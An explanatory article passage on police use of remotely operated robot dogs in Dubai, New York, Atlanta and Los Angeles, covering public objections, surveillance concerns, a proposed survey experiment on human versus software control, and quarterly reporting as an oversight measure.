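Dubai's police have been slower to use robot dogs. In 2018 they exhibited a prototype for guarding homes and embassies, with a camera that could film in every direction and send pictures to the owner or a police control room. Its developer hoped to add facial recognition. Six years later, an officer said the police were still doing research because the machines couldn't yet match trained dogs. In the meantime, the police had put cameras on the real dogs. These cameras give the control room a live view while a handler stays with the dog, so the police don't delegate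 any decision to software, but the cameras are no less intrusive for the people they film.

### A robot dog goes back, and returns

The New York police acquired a Boston Dynamics robot dog in December 2020 and used it at an apparent hostage situation in the Bronx. Residents, council members and civil-liberties groups objected, and the city ended the contract of about $94,000 in April 2021. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had criticised the use of "surveillance ground drones" on low-income communities of colour, as 404 Media recounts.

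Adams brought the robot dogs back in April 2023. Pusic and Garon report that the city bought two, with supporting technology, for about $750,000. Fortune (2023) reported that he dismissed the earlier opponents as "a few loud people" and said police would use the remote-controlled dogs in dangerous situations, such as when an armed suspect had barricaded himself in a building. The inspector general later concluded that the dogs should have had their own public policy instead of sharing one with cameras.

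Officers had steered the robot dogs remotely all along, so a promise of human control wouldn't have answered Ocasio-Cortez, who objected to surveillance and to where the police used it. Adams partly addressed this by restricting the robots' tasks, since a robot reserved for armed standoffs would film far fewer people than one on patrol. But that restriction depends on written policy, which a later mayor could change as easily as Adams had reversed his predecessor's decision.

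Dinner told WSB-TV that Atlanta residents like the programme because humans control it instead of AI. In the Fox 5 report, one resident called the robot dog's pursuit of an intruder "pretty cool", and a tenant quoted by IBTimes UK said she felt safer. Others online found the dogs eerie. Reporters choose whom to quote, and residents a robot protects may feel differently from visitors it tells to leave.

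A survey experiment could test Dinner's explanation by showing 1,000 people descriptions of a patrol robot that differ in only one sentence. Half would read "A person steers the robot and speaks through it", and the other half "Software steers the robot and speaks through it". With 500 people in each group, a difference in support of more than about six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The sample should include people who pass through the area as well as residents. Another version could vary where the operator sits or how long the company keeps the video, since people may care more about these than about who steers.

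In May 2023 the Los Angeles City Council voted 8 to 4 to accept a $278,000 robot dog as a gift from the Los Angeles Police Foundation, according to Pusic and Garon. A gift could have let the police avoid a debate about spending, but as a condition of accepting it, the council required them to report every quarter on how they used the robot, what resulted and any problems.

Quarterly reports could provide much better evidence than news stories because they cover routine uses as well as spectacular ones. Their value depends on what the police count as a problem. An officer might list a broken leg joint but not a neighbour whom the robot filmed through an open door. The council could ask the police to include public complaints and every mission that an officer considered but refused, with the reason. The refusals would show whether officers ever used their control to keep the robot away.
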